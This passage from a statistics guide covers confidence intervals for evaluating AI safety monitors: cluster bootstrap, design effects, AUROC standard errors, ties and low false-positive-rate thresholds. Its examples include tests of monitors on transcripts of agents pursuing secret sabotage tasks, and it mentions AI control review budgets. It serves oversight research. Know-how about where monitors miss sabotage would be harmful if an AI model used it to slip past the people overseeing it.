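Redrawing only the runs is legitimate when the target is the expected result on the tested items, not on new ones. Each resample then keeps every item and draws k runs with replacement from that item's k runs. But this gives a variance of W(k − 1)/k² per item, when the correct value is W/k. The bootstrap variance is therefore half the correct value with two runs and 20% too low with five. For an average, calculating W/(kN) directly avoids the problem.

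### Items that come in groups

Many tests of monitors use items that are not independent draws, unlike the items considered so far. Developers might write 20 tasks and have an agent attempt each one ten times. The ten transcripts of a task share the same files, instructions and opportunity for sabotage, so a monitor that misses sabotage in one will probably miss it in others.

The developers can fix this by applying the same procedure one level higher. They draw tasks with replacement, and each time they draw a task, they include all of its transcripts with all of their runs. They don't need to redraw transcripts within tasks, for the same reason that they don't need to redraw runs within items. In general, the procedure is to resample the highest-level unit that was randomly sampled and keep everything beneath it intact.

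*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for analysing evaluations, uses the same function to resample whole clusters whether each cluster contains repeated answers to one question or several questions about one passage.

For averages there is also a formula. Miller takes the clustered standard error from the social sciences. With n scores sᵢ and an overall average s̄, its square is

(ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

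where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. Suppose the overall average is 0.8. Two missed transcripts from the same task contribute (−0.8) × (−0.8), or 0.64, a caught and a missed one contribute −0.16, and two caught ones contribute 0.04. If the results within a task are unrelated, these products cancel out on average. If the misses cluster in a few tasks, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

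Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from its ordinary value of 0.44 points to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with only a few questions per passage, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

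When all groups have the same size, Miller's formula and a cluster bootstrap with unlimited resamples give the same variance for an average. If each group is the k runs of one item, the formula reduces to the standard error calculated from the item means. The same method therefore works for both repeated runs and related items.

### The design effect

A simpler expression helps with planning. Suppose every group has m items, every score has variance σ², and two scores from the same group have correlation r. The sum of a group's scores then has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms of rσ² each, for a total of mσ²(1 + (m − 1)r). Dividing by m² and by the number of groups gives

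variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

Suppose 200 harmful transcripts come from 20 tasks with ten transcripts each, and the correlation within a task is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. At a true positive rate of 0.8, the standard error for one run is 0.047 instead of 0.028, and the 200 transcripts give about as much precision as 71 independent ones. The same formula can be used to estimate the correlation from reported standard errors. MGSM has 2,500 questions in 250 groups of ten, and Miller's clustered standard error is 1.88 times the unclustered one, so the design effect is about 3.5 and the correlation about 0.28.

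Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the design effect to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, treating each subject as a group. The average group has about 859 questions, so a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance. The paper tests whether the benchmark can separate models with neighbouring ranks. The correction made the verdicts stricter, mainly because of three pairs.

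Whether that correction is appropriate depends on what the tester wants to predict. To predict results on new questions from the same 14 subjects, the tester should treat the subjects as fixed and resample questions within each one. To predict results on subjects that the benchmark doesn't include, the tester should resample subjects. Developers who test a monitor in several environments face the same decision, and treating the environments as fixed gives the narrower interval.

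Some tests have no single highest unit to resample. If three agent models each attempt the same 50 tasks, two transcripts can share an agent or a task, and neither grouping contains the other. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) has a similar structure, with 53 "runners" that share many of their test cases. It resamples the runners and then the cases within each, and acknowledges that this handles the dominant dependence but isn't a full resampling in both directions. For a monitor test with three agents, the practical choice is to resample tasks and report the result as valid only for those agents, because three are too few to estimate the variation between agents.

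### What group resampling changes in published tests

Resampling items instead of individual scores can widen the intervals but have little effect on the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models by the research ideas they propose. Each of its 200 sets of background literature has four proposals, which form six pairs, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs made the intervals for the models' ratings 11% to 27% wider, but all 10,000 resamples produced the same ranking.

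Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims to go beyond the evidence and checked whether seven language-model judges changed their verdicts. The judges reacted to 38% of edits that widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, and to 26% of edits that made a claim more confident. Several edited pairs came from the same original sentence, so the researchers resampled original sentences rather than pairs. The 12-point gap had a confidence interval of 5 to 19 points.

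*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) uses 154 test cases that are variants of 24 source tables, and its bootstrap resamples the source tables. The number of source tables describes the sample size better than the number of test cases does. Miller similarly suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

Group resampling is possible only if the testers keep the individual scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates from a judge that graded 670 texts in each condition, which came from 52 prompts. Because only the overall rates were kept, the paper uses a standard interval for a proportion but calculates it as if there were 52 texts. This in effect assumes that all texts from one prompt received the same score, and it makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide as one for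 670 independent texts. The true uncertainty is probably between the two, but estimating it would require the individual scores.

### Too few groups

Bootstrap intervals are reliable only when there are many independent units to resample. With G groups, the bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of (G − 1)/G, and the percentiles do not account for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from few groups. If the group averages are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 85% of the time with 5 groups, 90% with 10, 93% with 20 and 94% with 50. Coverage is usually lower when the averages are skewed.

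Adding transcripts to the existing groups doesn't help. The test by Storf and colleagues described in the first section has 3,750 harmful transcripts from five environments. If the environments contributed equally and the correlation within an environment were 0.05, the design effect would be about 38. The developers could then estimate performance in new environments about as precisely as they could with 97 transcripts that each came from a different environment. They would also have to estimate the variation between environments from five environment averages.

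When the metric is an average and there are few groups, developers can calculate the standard error from the group averages, dividing by G − 1, where G is the number of groups. They can then replace the multiplier 1.96 with the one from Student's t distribution, which is 2.78 for 5 groups, 2.26 for 10 and 2.09 for 20. The interval for five environments will be wide, but it reflects the actual uncertainty. Developers can instead treat the environments as fixed and say so.

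*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 84 generated answers per item. Its pilot had only 20 items and shows how fragile results from so few items can be. The study's bootstrap draws items with all their answers and gives each copy of a repeated item a new identifier, so that the software doesn't merge the copies into one group. This matters whenever the analysis uses the groups, for example to calculate a clustered standard error inside each resample.

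For one effect on refusals, the percentile interval ran from 0.04 to 1.03, which excludes zero. A studentized bootstrap, which divides each resample's deviation by that resample's own standard error, gave a p-value of 0.062, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The two methods usually agree closely, but with 20 items they disagreed on whether the effect was significant.

Rare outcomes can also make some resamples unusable. In the same pilot, few answers complied with harmful requests, and the software could not fit the statistical model to 26 of 1,000 resamples. The researchers dropped these and relied mainly on a large-sample test, which gave a p-value of 0.025. With 20 items, it's not obvious that this test is more reliable than the bootstrap. Bürger and colleagues also had undefined resamples, because they score an attribute only when enough items pass a filter. They discard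 these resamples but publish no score when more than a tenth of all resamples are undefined. That rule is worth copying, since dropping unusable resamples tends to make an unstable result look stable.

Groups of unequal size need care even when there are many of them. *A Proportional Random Effect Block Bootstrap for General Clustered Data* (2025) notes that cluster resamples differ in their number of observations. This is harmless for a true positive rate as long as the developers divide the number of flags in each resample by the number of transcripts in that resample, not by the original number. But if one task supplies half of all the transcripts, the result depends heavily on how often that task is drawn, and no form of resampling can make up for the lack of other tasks.

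### Percentile and BCa intervals

The algorithm above produces a percentile interval, which is the middle 95% of the resampled results. It works well when those results are roughly symmetric around the observed value and their spread would be about the same if the true value were a little higher or lower. Metrics near the end of their range often violate both conditions. For example, if a monitor has a true positive rate of 0.97, resampled rates can fall much further below that value than above it.

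The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same resamples but reads off different percentiles. It needs two numbers. The bias correction, z₀, measures how far the share of resampled results below the observed value departs from one half, in units of the normal distribution. The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true value. Software usually estimates it by leaving out one item at a time and looking at how lopsided the resulting changes are. When the data come in groups, it has to leave out a whole group at a time. The adjusted percentile is

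Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper end. If z₀ and a are both zero, the result is the ordinary percentile interval. If 54% of the resampled results are below the observed value, z₀ is 0.1. With an acceleration of 0.03, the interval would run from the 4.8th to the 98.9th percentile instead of from the 2.5th to the 97.5th, which moves both ends up.

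BCa often brings only a small gain. In Indeed's simulation, BCa made no measurable difference for accuracy. The simulation also covered Cohen's κ, which measures how far the judge's labels agree with the correct ones beyond chance. With five runs per item, BCa raised the coverage for κ from 93.9% to 94.2% at 100 items and from 94.3% to 94.8% at 200. Each change is within the simulation's noise, but the changes all go in the same direction. Indeed recommends BCa for metrics that are not simple averages, but warns that its two corrections are least precise for small, skewed samples, where they matter most.

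Neither interval can reflect an outcome that doesn't occur in the data. If a monitor flags all 30 harmful items in a test, every resample has a true positive rate of 100% and the interval has no width. For independent items with one run each, the developers can use the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that here gives a range of 89% to 100%. For grouped data, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes adding an invented individual to the pool before resampling, so that it appears in some resamples. This should give the interval some width if the invented individual's results include at least one error, but the interval then depends partly on made-up data.

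### How many resamples, and when a formula is enough

Resampling needs no further calls to the monitor, so extra resamples add only computing time. Published tests use between 1,000 resamples, in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, and 20,000, for one analysis in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. The ends of the interval depend on the most extreme 2.5% of results on each side, which is only 25 values out of 1,000. For a roughly normal spread, repeating the bootstrap with 1,000 new resamples typically moves each end by about 4% of the distance between that end and the estimate. With 10,000 resamples, the movement falls to about 1.4%, which is good enough for nearly any report. A standard error needs fewer resamples because it uses all the results, and 1,000 give it to within about 2%.

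The number of resamples also limits how small a p-value a resampling test can resolve. Chandrahas notes that the minimum is about 1/(R + 1) for R resamples, or about 0.001 for 1,000. Testers who compare many monitors, and so require very small p-values, need more resamples.

Using more resamples reduces only the noise from the resampling itself. It doesn't correct for resampling the wrong unit, and 20,000 resamples of five environments still draw on only five environments.

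Before relying on any of these methods in an unusual design, developers can simulate data with a known answer and count how often the interval contains it, as Indeed did. They need enough trials to measure this coverage precisely. Chandrahas checked the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 synthetic trials, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is enough to expose a serious error in the code, but it could easily miss a true coverage of 93%.

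The bootstrap can be unnecessary for averages. In Indeed's test with 200 items and five runs, coverage was 94.7% for the normal approximation (the mean ± 1.96 standard errors) and 95.2% for the cluster bootstrap, with average widths of 0.0594 and 0.0592. This supports Miller's view that averages don't need resampling. Although Indeed agrees, it still prefers the bootstrap as a single method for every metric.

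For a true positive rate, the formula is easier to check and gives the same answer on every computer, so it's the better choice when there are at least a few dozen independent units and the rate is not close to 0 or 1. The bootstrap is worth using when no formula fits the design. For κ with one run per item, the standard formula did as well as the bootstrap in Indeed's simulation. Indeed reports no known clean extension of that formula to several runs per item, whereas the cluster bootstrap needed no change.

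## Bootstrapping the area under the ROC curve

The AUROC is an average over all pairs of one harmful and one benign item. A pair counts as 1 point if the harmful item scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 if it scores lower. Suppose a monitor scores three harmful transcripts 9, 7 and 4, and three benign ones 5, 4 and 2. The 9 and the 7 are each higher than all three benign scores, which gives 6 points. The harmful 4 is higher than the 2, equal to the benign 4 and lower than the 5, which adds 1.5. The total is 7.5 points from 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.833.

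Pairs that share an item are not independent. If the benign transcript that scored 5 had scored 10 instead, the monitor would have misranked two more pairs and the AUROC would have fallen to 0.611. With 100 harmful and 100 benign items, treating the 10,000 pairs as independent draws at an AUROC of 0.85 would give a standard error of 0.0036. The correct value is about 0.028, nearly eight times as large. The items are the independent draws, so the bootstrap has to resample items and rebuild the pairs.

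Software can calculate the area from ranks instead of going through the pairs one by one, using a formula that Brunner and Konietschke (2024) give in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*. The software ranks all scores together from lowest to highest, giving tied scores their average rank. It then takes the mean rank of the harmful items, subtracts half of (number of harmful items + 1), and divides by the number of benign items. In the example, the harmful ranks are 6, 5 and 2.5, with a mean of 4.5, and (4.5 − 2)/3 is again 0.833. Using ranks saves a lot of time when a test has thousands of items and the bootstrap repeats the calculation 10,000 times.

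### Resampling each class separately

The usual procedure samples with replacement from the harmful items, drawing as many as the test had, then does the same for the benign items. One resample of the six transcripts might contain harmful scores of 9, 4 and 4 and benign scores of 5, 2 and 2, for an AUROC of 7/9. Repeated items create no artificial ties, because the AUROC only compares harmful items with benign ones.

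Resampling harmful and harmless transcripts separately matches how most tests of monitors are designed. Developers decide in advance how many transcripts of each kind to collect, so a repeat of the experiment would have the same number of each. Separate resampling also ensures that every resample contains both kinds, which AUROC requires. If a test has 5 harmful transcripts among 500 and the bootstrap draws from all 500 together, about 0.7% of resamples contain no harmful transcript, so their AUROC is undefined.

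Developers should not resample the classes separately in two situations. One is when chance decided how many items of each class there are and the metric depends on that number. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) evaluate scores meant to reveal which of a model's answers to mathematics problems are wrong. They resample right and wrong answers separately for the AUROC, but they resample them together when measuring how much accuracy improves if the lowest-scoring 10% of questions get five new attempts and a majority vote. That gain depends on how many of the original answers were wrong, which would change in a new sample of questions.

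Harmful and benign items can also come from the same groups. Storf and colleagues' agents all get an ordinary main task, and the harmful runs add a secret one, so a main task can appear under both labels. The developers should then draw whole tasks with all their harmful and benign transcripts, as in the cluster bootstrap. Resampling harmful and benign transcripts separately would probably make the interval too wide. A task that involves passwords may raise the suspicion scores of all its transcripts, and the higher harmful scores partly offset the effect of the higher benign ones on the area under the curve.

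### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Because the AUROC is an average over pairs, its variance is a sum of covariances between pairs. Two pairs with no item in common contribute nothing. Let A be the AUROC, with n_h harmful and n_b benign items. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the squared standard error as

[A(1 − A) + (n_h − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_b − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_h × n_b)

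Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful items both score above one random benign item, and Q₂ is the probability that one random harmful item scores above two random benign ones. The first term is the variance of a single pair when there are no ties. The second comes from pairs that share a benign item, and the third from pairs that share a harmful one.

Testers can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the scores, but Hanley and McNeil offered a shortcut that needs only the AUROC, A, and the two sample sizes. If both sets of scores follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

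For an AUROC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.7391, Q₂ is 0.7811 and A² is 0.7225. With 100 items in each class, the squared standard error is

(0.1275 + 99 × 0.0166 + 99 × 0.0586) / 10,000 = 0.00076

The standard error is therefore 0.028, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.90. With 500 items per class, the standard error is 0.012 and the interval is about 0.83 to 0.87. As with a plain average, five times as many items make the interval about √5 times narrower. Some versions of the formula, such as the one in Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, divide by (n_h − 1)(n_b − 1) instead, which makes little difference to the result at these sizes.

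The shortcut is convenient for planning, before any scores exist. But it assumes a particular shape for the score distributions, and monitors with the same AUROC can have quite different standard errors depending on that shape.

| Scores behind an AUROC of 0.85 | 100 items per class | 500 items per class |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (the shortcut) | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Normal, with equal spread in both classes | 0.027 | 0.012 |
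| 15% of harmful items below every benign item, the rest above | 0.036 | 0.016 |

The last row describes a plausible monitor that recognises most sabotage but scores one kind as unusually clean work. Its AUROC is the share of harmful items it recognises, so the standard error is that of a proportion, √(0.85 × 0.15/100). A nominal 95% interval from the shortcut would cover the true AUROC only about 87% of the time.

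Hanley and McNeil wanted a cautious formula, so they chose the exponential distribution, which gave a larger variance than the other distributions they tried. Brunner and Konietschke object that the variance can be even larger. Its maximum is A(1 − A) divided by the size of the smaller class, which the last row reaches. This maximum is a better choice for developers who want a cautious plan and know nothing about the distribution of their scores.

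### DeLong's method

Once the scores are available, there is no need to assume a shape for their distribution. The standard method comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It computes each item's placement, which is the share of opposite-class items against which the monitor ranks it correctly, counting a tie as one half.

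In the example with six transcripts, the harmful items that scored 9, 7 and 4 have placements of 1, 1 and 0.5. The benign items that scored 5, 4 and 2 have placements of 0.667, 0.833 and 1. Both sets average 0.833, the AUROC. This turns an average over pairs into something close to two ordinary averages over items, and the squared standard error is

(variance of the harmful placements)/n_h + (variance of the benign placements)/n_b

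with n − 1 in the denominator of each variance. Here that is 0.0833/3 + 0.0278/3, or 0.037, and the standard error is 0.19.

The variance of the AUROC has a separate term for each class, so adding items to one class reduces only that class's term. If the scores are normal with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.85, the variance of the placements is about 0.035 in each class. A test with 100 harmful items then has a standard error of at least 0.019, however many benign items it has. One of Gulati and Wunder's tests has 1,319 answers, but the model got only about 80 of them wrong. The judge's AUROC was 0.848, and under the same assumption its standard error would be about 0.022. The term for the wrong answers alone would give a standard error of 0.021.

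DeLong's variance estimate has a small bias because the placements depend on a finite sample of the opposite class. Brunner and Konietschke derive a formula for this bias. For normal scores with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.85, it implies that the estimate is on average about 7.5% too high with 10 items per class and less than 1% too high with 100. They recommend an unbiased estimator, which dates back to Bamber in 1975 and gives 0.17 instead of 0.19 for the six transcripts. In simulations with 10 items per class, it was also more accurate than DeLong's for most of the score distributions they tried. With 100 or more items per class, the choice of estimator makes no practical difference.

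### What the formulas and the bootstrap assume

All three approaches need independent items. Unlike the other two, the Hanley-McNeil shortcut also assumes a particular shape for the score distributions. With six transcripts, the bootstrap can be computed exactly because there are only 27 × 27 possible resamples. The standard deviation of the AUROC over all of them is 0.17. In larger samples, resampling each class separately gives nearly the same standard error as DeLong's method, since both measure how much the placements vary.

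The methods differ more in the shape of the interval. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a symmetric interval that can extend above 1. With an AUROC of 0.98 and 50 items per class, the Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.014 and the interval runs from 0.952 to 1.008. A percentile bootstrap interval can't exceed 1, because no resample has an AUROC above 1. If the monitor separates the two classes perfectly, every method here gives a standard error of zero. Cho and colleagues mention an exact method by Obuchowski and Lieber for AUROCs close to 1.

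*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses DeLong's method for the AUROC and a bootstrap over patients for recall, the F1 score (which combines recall and precision) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Developers who report only an AUROC on independent items can use DeLong's method instead of resampling. If they also report a partial AUROC, or their items come in groups, it's simpler to bootstrap everything.

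### Several runs of each item

With k runs per item, developers can calculate the AUROC for each run and average the k results. To get an interval, they apply the cluster bootstrap to each class and repeat this calculation on every resample.

In the first section's table of ten transcripts, the AUROC was 0.86 in the first run and 0.90 in the second, which gives an average estimate of 0.88. Like the formula for an ordinary average, DeLong's method can be extended to multiple runs by averaging each item's placements over its runs before calculating the variances. The harmful transcripts A to E then have placements of 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the benign transcripts F to J have 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1. The standard error is 0.113, compared with 0.123 for the first run alone.

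The placements also show how the two kinds of noise enter. Write B and W for the between-item and within-item variance of the placements, with a subscript for the class. Then the variance of the averaged AUROC is approximately

(B_h + W_h/k)/n_h + (B_b + W_b/k)/n_b

This applies the earlier formula for an average to each class separately. More runs can therefore reduce the variance from one class more than from the other. For example, a monitor might score ordinary benign work consistently but subtle sabotage inconsistently.

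Pooling the scores of all runs before calculating one AUROC gives a slightly different estimate, 0.875 for the ten transcripts, because it also compares harmful scores from one run with benign scores from the other. If the runs are independent, both calculations estimate the same quantity. Calculating the AUROC within each run is safer when something, such as a model update, may have shifted every score in a run. A uniform shift doesn't change the AUROC within a run, which depends only on the order of the scores, but the shift does distort comparisons across runs.

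### Averaging the scores first

Developers could also average each transcript's k scores and calculate one AUROC from the averages. This measures the performance of a different monitor, one that scores every transcript k times and outputs the mean.

A monitor that averages scores over several runs is usually better than one that uses a single run, because averaging reduces the chance variation that puts some pairs in the wrong order. Suppose the scores of both classes are normal with the same spread, differences between items account for three quarters of the variance within each class, and a single run has an AUROC of 0.85. The mean of five runs then has an AUROC of 0.877. If differences between items account for only half the variance, it rises to 0.91. The first gain, 0.027, is about one standard error with 100 items per class, so a developer who deploys a single run but reports the AUROC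 of averaged scores would noticeably overstate the deployed monitor's performance.

Averaging does not always produce this gain. In the table of ten transcripts, both calculations give 0.88. Averaging can even make the ranking worse. Suppose a monitor gives a certain harmful transcript a 9 in the 40% of runs where it recognises the harm and a 1 in the rest, and gives every benign transcript a 5. A single run ranks the harmful transcript above the benign ones 40% of the time, but its mean score over many runs is 4.2, which ranks it below all of them.

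Storf and colleagues measured how much the choice can matter when they decided what kind of score their monitors should give. They tested three models on two sets of synthetic transcripts and compared a yes/no answer, the average of five yes/no answers, a whole number from 1 to 10, and a whole number from 1 to 100. The metric was their partial AUROC, on which random scores get 0.1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they report:

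| Score | Calls per transcript | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 | 0.269 |
| Average of five yes/no answers | 5 | 0.495 |
| One score from 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.905 |

Calculating the partial AUROC for each of the five yes/no answers and then averaging the results would have given about 0.27 again, with less run-to-run noise. Averaging the answers before calculating the partial AUROC produced a score with six possible values and nearly doubled the partial AUROC. The five answers must have disagreed on many transcripts, because averaging identical answers would have left the scores unchanged.

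The comparison is a good reason to ask for a graded score, since one graded score did far better than the average of five answers. It doesn't show that repeated runs are useless, because it didn't include an average of five scores from 1 to 10.

Gulati and Wunder average in a similar way but make clear what they are evaluating. One of their detectors is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Because its training depends on random starting values, they train five copies and use the average of their outputs for every ranking. Their AUROC therefore describes the five-copy ensemble, not a typical single copy. Their bootstrap keeps the trained copies and generated answers fixed, so the intervals account for variation from sampling new questions, but not from retraining the probe or generating new answers to the same questions. They measure training variation separately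 and say that covering all the variation would also require repeated generation.

### Ties from coarse scores

Much of the difference between the score formats comes from ties. A yes/no answer has only two values, so a harmful and a benign transcript tie whenever the monitor gives both the same answer. In the first run of the ten-transcript table, the full scores have an AUROC of 0.86 with one tie among 25 pairs. If the monitor had said only whether each score reached 7, 11 of the 25 pairs would tie and the AUROC would be 0.70. For any yes/no monitor,

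AUROC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

The partial AUROC can fall more. The ROC curve of a yes/no monitor has a single point between its two ends, joined to them by straight lines. If the monitor flags more than 20% of benign transcripts, the whole range of false positive rates up to 0.20 lies under the first line, and the rescaled partial AUROC is 0.1 times the ratio of the true to the false positive rate. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 33% of benign ones would score 0.27, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Storf and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, so this is only one possible explanation of Gemini's score. But a monitor can get a poor partial AUROC simply because it has no threshold strict enough for the range.

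A finer scale helps only if the model uses the extra values. On the scale from 1 to 100, models tend to choose multiples of 5, so in practice they use about 20 values. Storf and colleagues kept the scale from 1 to 10 because it was simpler. Because a sampled yes/no verdict discards most of the information about the ranking, Gulati and Wunder use the judge's probability of "yes" as its score, which avoids nearly all ties.

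Radiologists also use coarse scales. Hanley and McNeil analyse one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The AUROC computed from pairs of scans is 0.893, and the area under a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings is 0.911. Hanley and McNeil prefer to think of the true area as what a reader would achieve with an infinitely fine scale, so they consider 0.893 slightly too low. For a monitor, the coarse scale is part of the system developers will deploy, so the AUROC with ties describes that system correctly. The area under a smooth curve would reflect distinctions the monitor can't make.

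Ties have little direct effect on the standard error. In the general formula, they reduce the variance of a single pair, already a small term, by a quarter of the probability of a tie. About 10% of pairs tie on the brain scans. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which assumes no ties, gives a standard error of 0.032, and DeLong's method gives 0.031 for the same ratings.

A mistake in how the software counts ties is more serious. For the yes/no version of the ten transcripts, counting ties as losses would give an AUROC of 0.48, and counting them as wins would give 0.92. The bootstrap would repeat the mistake in every resample, so the interval would look normal but lie in the wrong place. Giving every item the same score is a quick check, since the AUROC should then be exactly 0.5.

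### Readers and cases in radiology

Radiology has dealt with this problem for longer. Studies that compare two ways of imaging a disease usually have several radiologists rate the same scans, and the result depends on which radiologists and which patients took part. Multi-reader, multi-case analysis estimates both sources of uncertainty together. The readers are the radiologists, who are similar to language-model judges, and the cases are the patients, who correspond to the items being judged.

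Roe and Metz proposed a common model for the ratings. In the notation of *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a rating is the sum of a mean for diseased or healthy cases, an effect of the imaging test, an effect of the reader, an effect of the case, interactions between these, and an error term. Readers and cases are random draws from larger populations. Reader effects can differ between diseased and healthy cases. This is essential for the AUROC, which improves if a radiologist rates only the diseased scans higher but stays the same if they rate every scan one point higher, because the order of the scans doesn't change.

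For a single imaging test with J readers and N cases, the variance of the average AUROC has roughly this form:

reader/J + case/N + (reader-by-case + error)/(J × N)

The reader part reflects differences in skill, and only more readers reduce it. The case part reflects scans that are hard for everyone, and only more cases reduce it. The reader-by-case part reflects scans that are hard for some readers but not for others. Error is the variation between repeated ratings of the same scan by the same reader. If each reader rates each scan only once, we can't separate the reader-by-case part from error, just as we can't separate B from W with a single run of a monitor.

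Obuchowski and Rockette's related approach applies the decomposition to each reader's AUROC instead of the individual ratings. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* defines a reader's true accuracy in this approach as the expected AUROC over random samples of cases. The corresponding quantity for a monitor is its expected AUROC on new items.

The same paper shows that knowing what a variance component means can help catch errors. The test-by-reader component equals half the variance, across readers, of the difference between a reader's true AUROCs on the two tests. If all true AUROCs lie between 0.5 and 1, these differences lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the component can't exceed 0.125. An earlier study reported 20 such components, and 14 exceeded this limit, apparently because of a calculation error.

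The approach is still in use. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used it to compare radiologists' AUROCs, treating readers and cases as random. Each reader gave every case a continuous score, which was used for the AUROC, and a yes/no decision about recalling the patient, which was used for the error rates.

Five runs of one monitor count as one reader in such an analysis, because all runs of the same model with the same prompt have the same expected score on every transcript, and so the same skill and blind spots. The reader and reader-by-case parts are therefore zero, and the formula reduces to case/N + error/(k × N), which is (B + W/k)/N again. Entering the runs as five readers would make the analysis use only five values to estimate a reader variance that is known to be zero, and could widen the interval for no reason.

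*Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) explains that researchers check for false positives in reader studies by simulating two imaging tests with the same expected AUROC. The tests in the usual simulations still differ in other ways, and the paper shows how to simulate two tests that are identical in every respect. Developers of monitors can produce real data of this kind by running one monitor twice and treating the runs as two monitors.

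A different model or a different prompt counts as a new reader. Suppose five models given the same prompt have true AUROCs of 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90. The standard deviation between them is 0.038, about three times the standard error of 0.012 for a single model tested on 500 items per class. Testing one model on more transcripts or running it more times would not reveal this spread. Developers who have already chosen a model to deploy can ignore it. Researchers who want to claim that language models in general can detect sabotage have to account for it, so they need a sample of models as well as a sample of transcripts.

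## Intervals at low false positive rates

Harmful transcripts are rare in deployment and people can review only a few of the transcripts a monitor flags, so developers care most about thresholds that flag very little benign work. Suppose the monitor catches 8 of the 10 harmful transcripts in the earlier example of 100,000. At a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts are harmful. At a rate of 0.1% the share rises to about 7%, and at 0.01% to about 44%.

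The AUROC is a poor guide to performance at low false positive rates. Suppose monitor R scores 40% of harmful transcripts above every benign one, and its scores for the rest have the same distribution as its scores for benign transcripts. Monitor S's scores for harmful and benign transcripts follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the mean is a little higher for harmful ones. Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.70, but at a false positive rate of 1%, R catches 41% of harmful transcripts and S catches 6%.

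*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of benign ones. The paper takes the idea of a review budget from AI control research, where an earlier study allowed for human review of 2% of transcripts. It avoids precision and the F1 score because both depend on the proportion of harmful transcripts, which is far higher in a benchmark than in deployment.

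### A handful of benign items

In a test with 500 benign items, a false positive rate of 1% means five flags. If the developers chose the threshold in advance, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Its lower end is the rate at which five or more flags would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would. On 100,000 benign transcripts, reviewers could therefore receive from about 300 to 2,300 false alarms.

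The usual formula, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, gives 0.1% to 1.9%, and a percentile bootstrap gives about 0.2% to 2.0%. Both upper limits are too low, which is worse than being too high for a team with limited time to review.

Developers often choose the threshold from the test data, for example by setting it at the fifth-highest of the 500 benign scores. The observed rate is then 1% by construction, so it is not evidence that the true rate is 1%. The exact interval is still valid if no scores tie, because the share of all benign transcripts that score above the fifth-highest of 500 random ones follows the same known distribution however the scores are distributed.

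### Reselecting the threshold or fixing it

An uncertain threshold also makes the true positive rate uncertain. To bootstrap the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, the developers:

1. Draw 500 benign items with replacement and find the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of them.
2. Draw as many harmful items as the test had, with replacement, and calculate the share that this threshold flags.
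3. Repeat both steps several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Because the threshold changes between resamples, the interval is for the monitor's true positive rate when its actual false positive rate is 1%. Researchers need this interval when they report how well a monitor performs at that false positive rate.

If a developer has already decided to flag every transcript that scores 8 or more and wants to know what share of new harmful transcripts this will catch, the threshold should stay at 8 in every resample. If the items are independent and each is run once, a binomial interval can be used instead of the bootstrap. The developer also needs a separate interval for the false positive rate at 8, which may not be 1%.

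The difference between the two intervals can be large. Let T be the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and s the slope of the ROC curve at that point. With n_h harmful and n_b benign items, the variance with a reselected threshold is approximately

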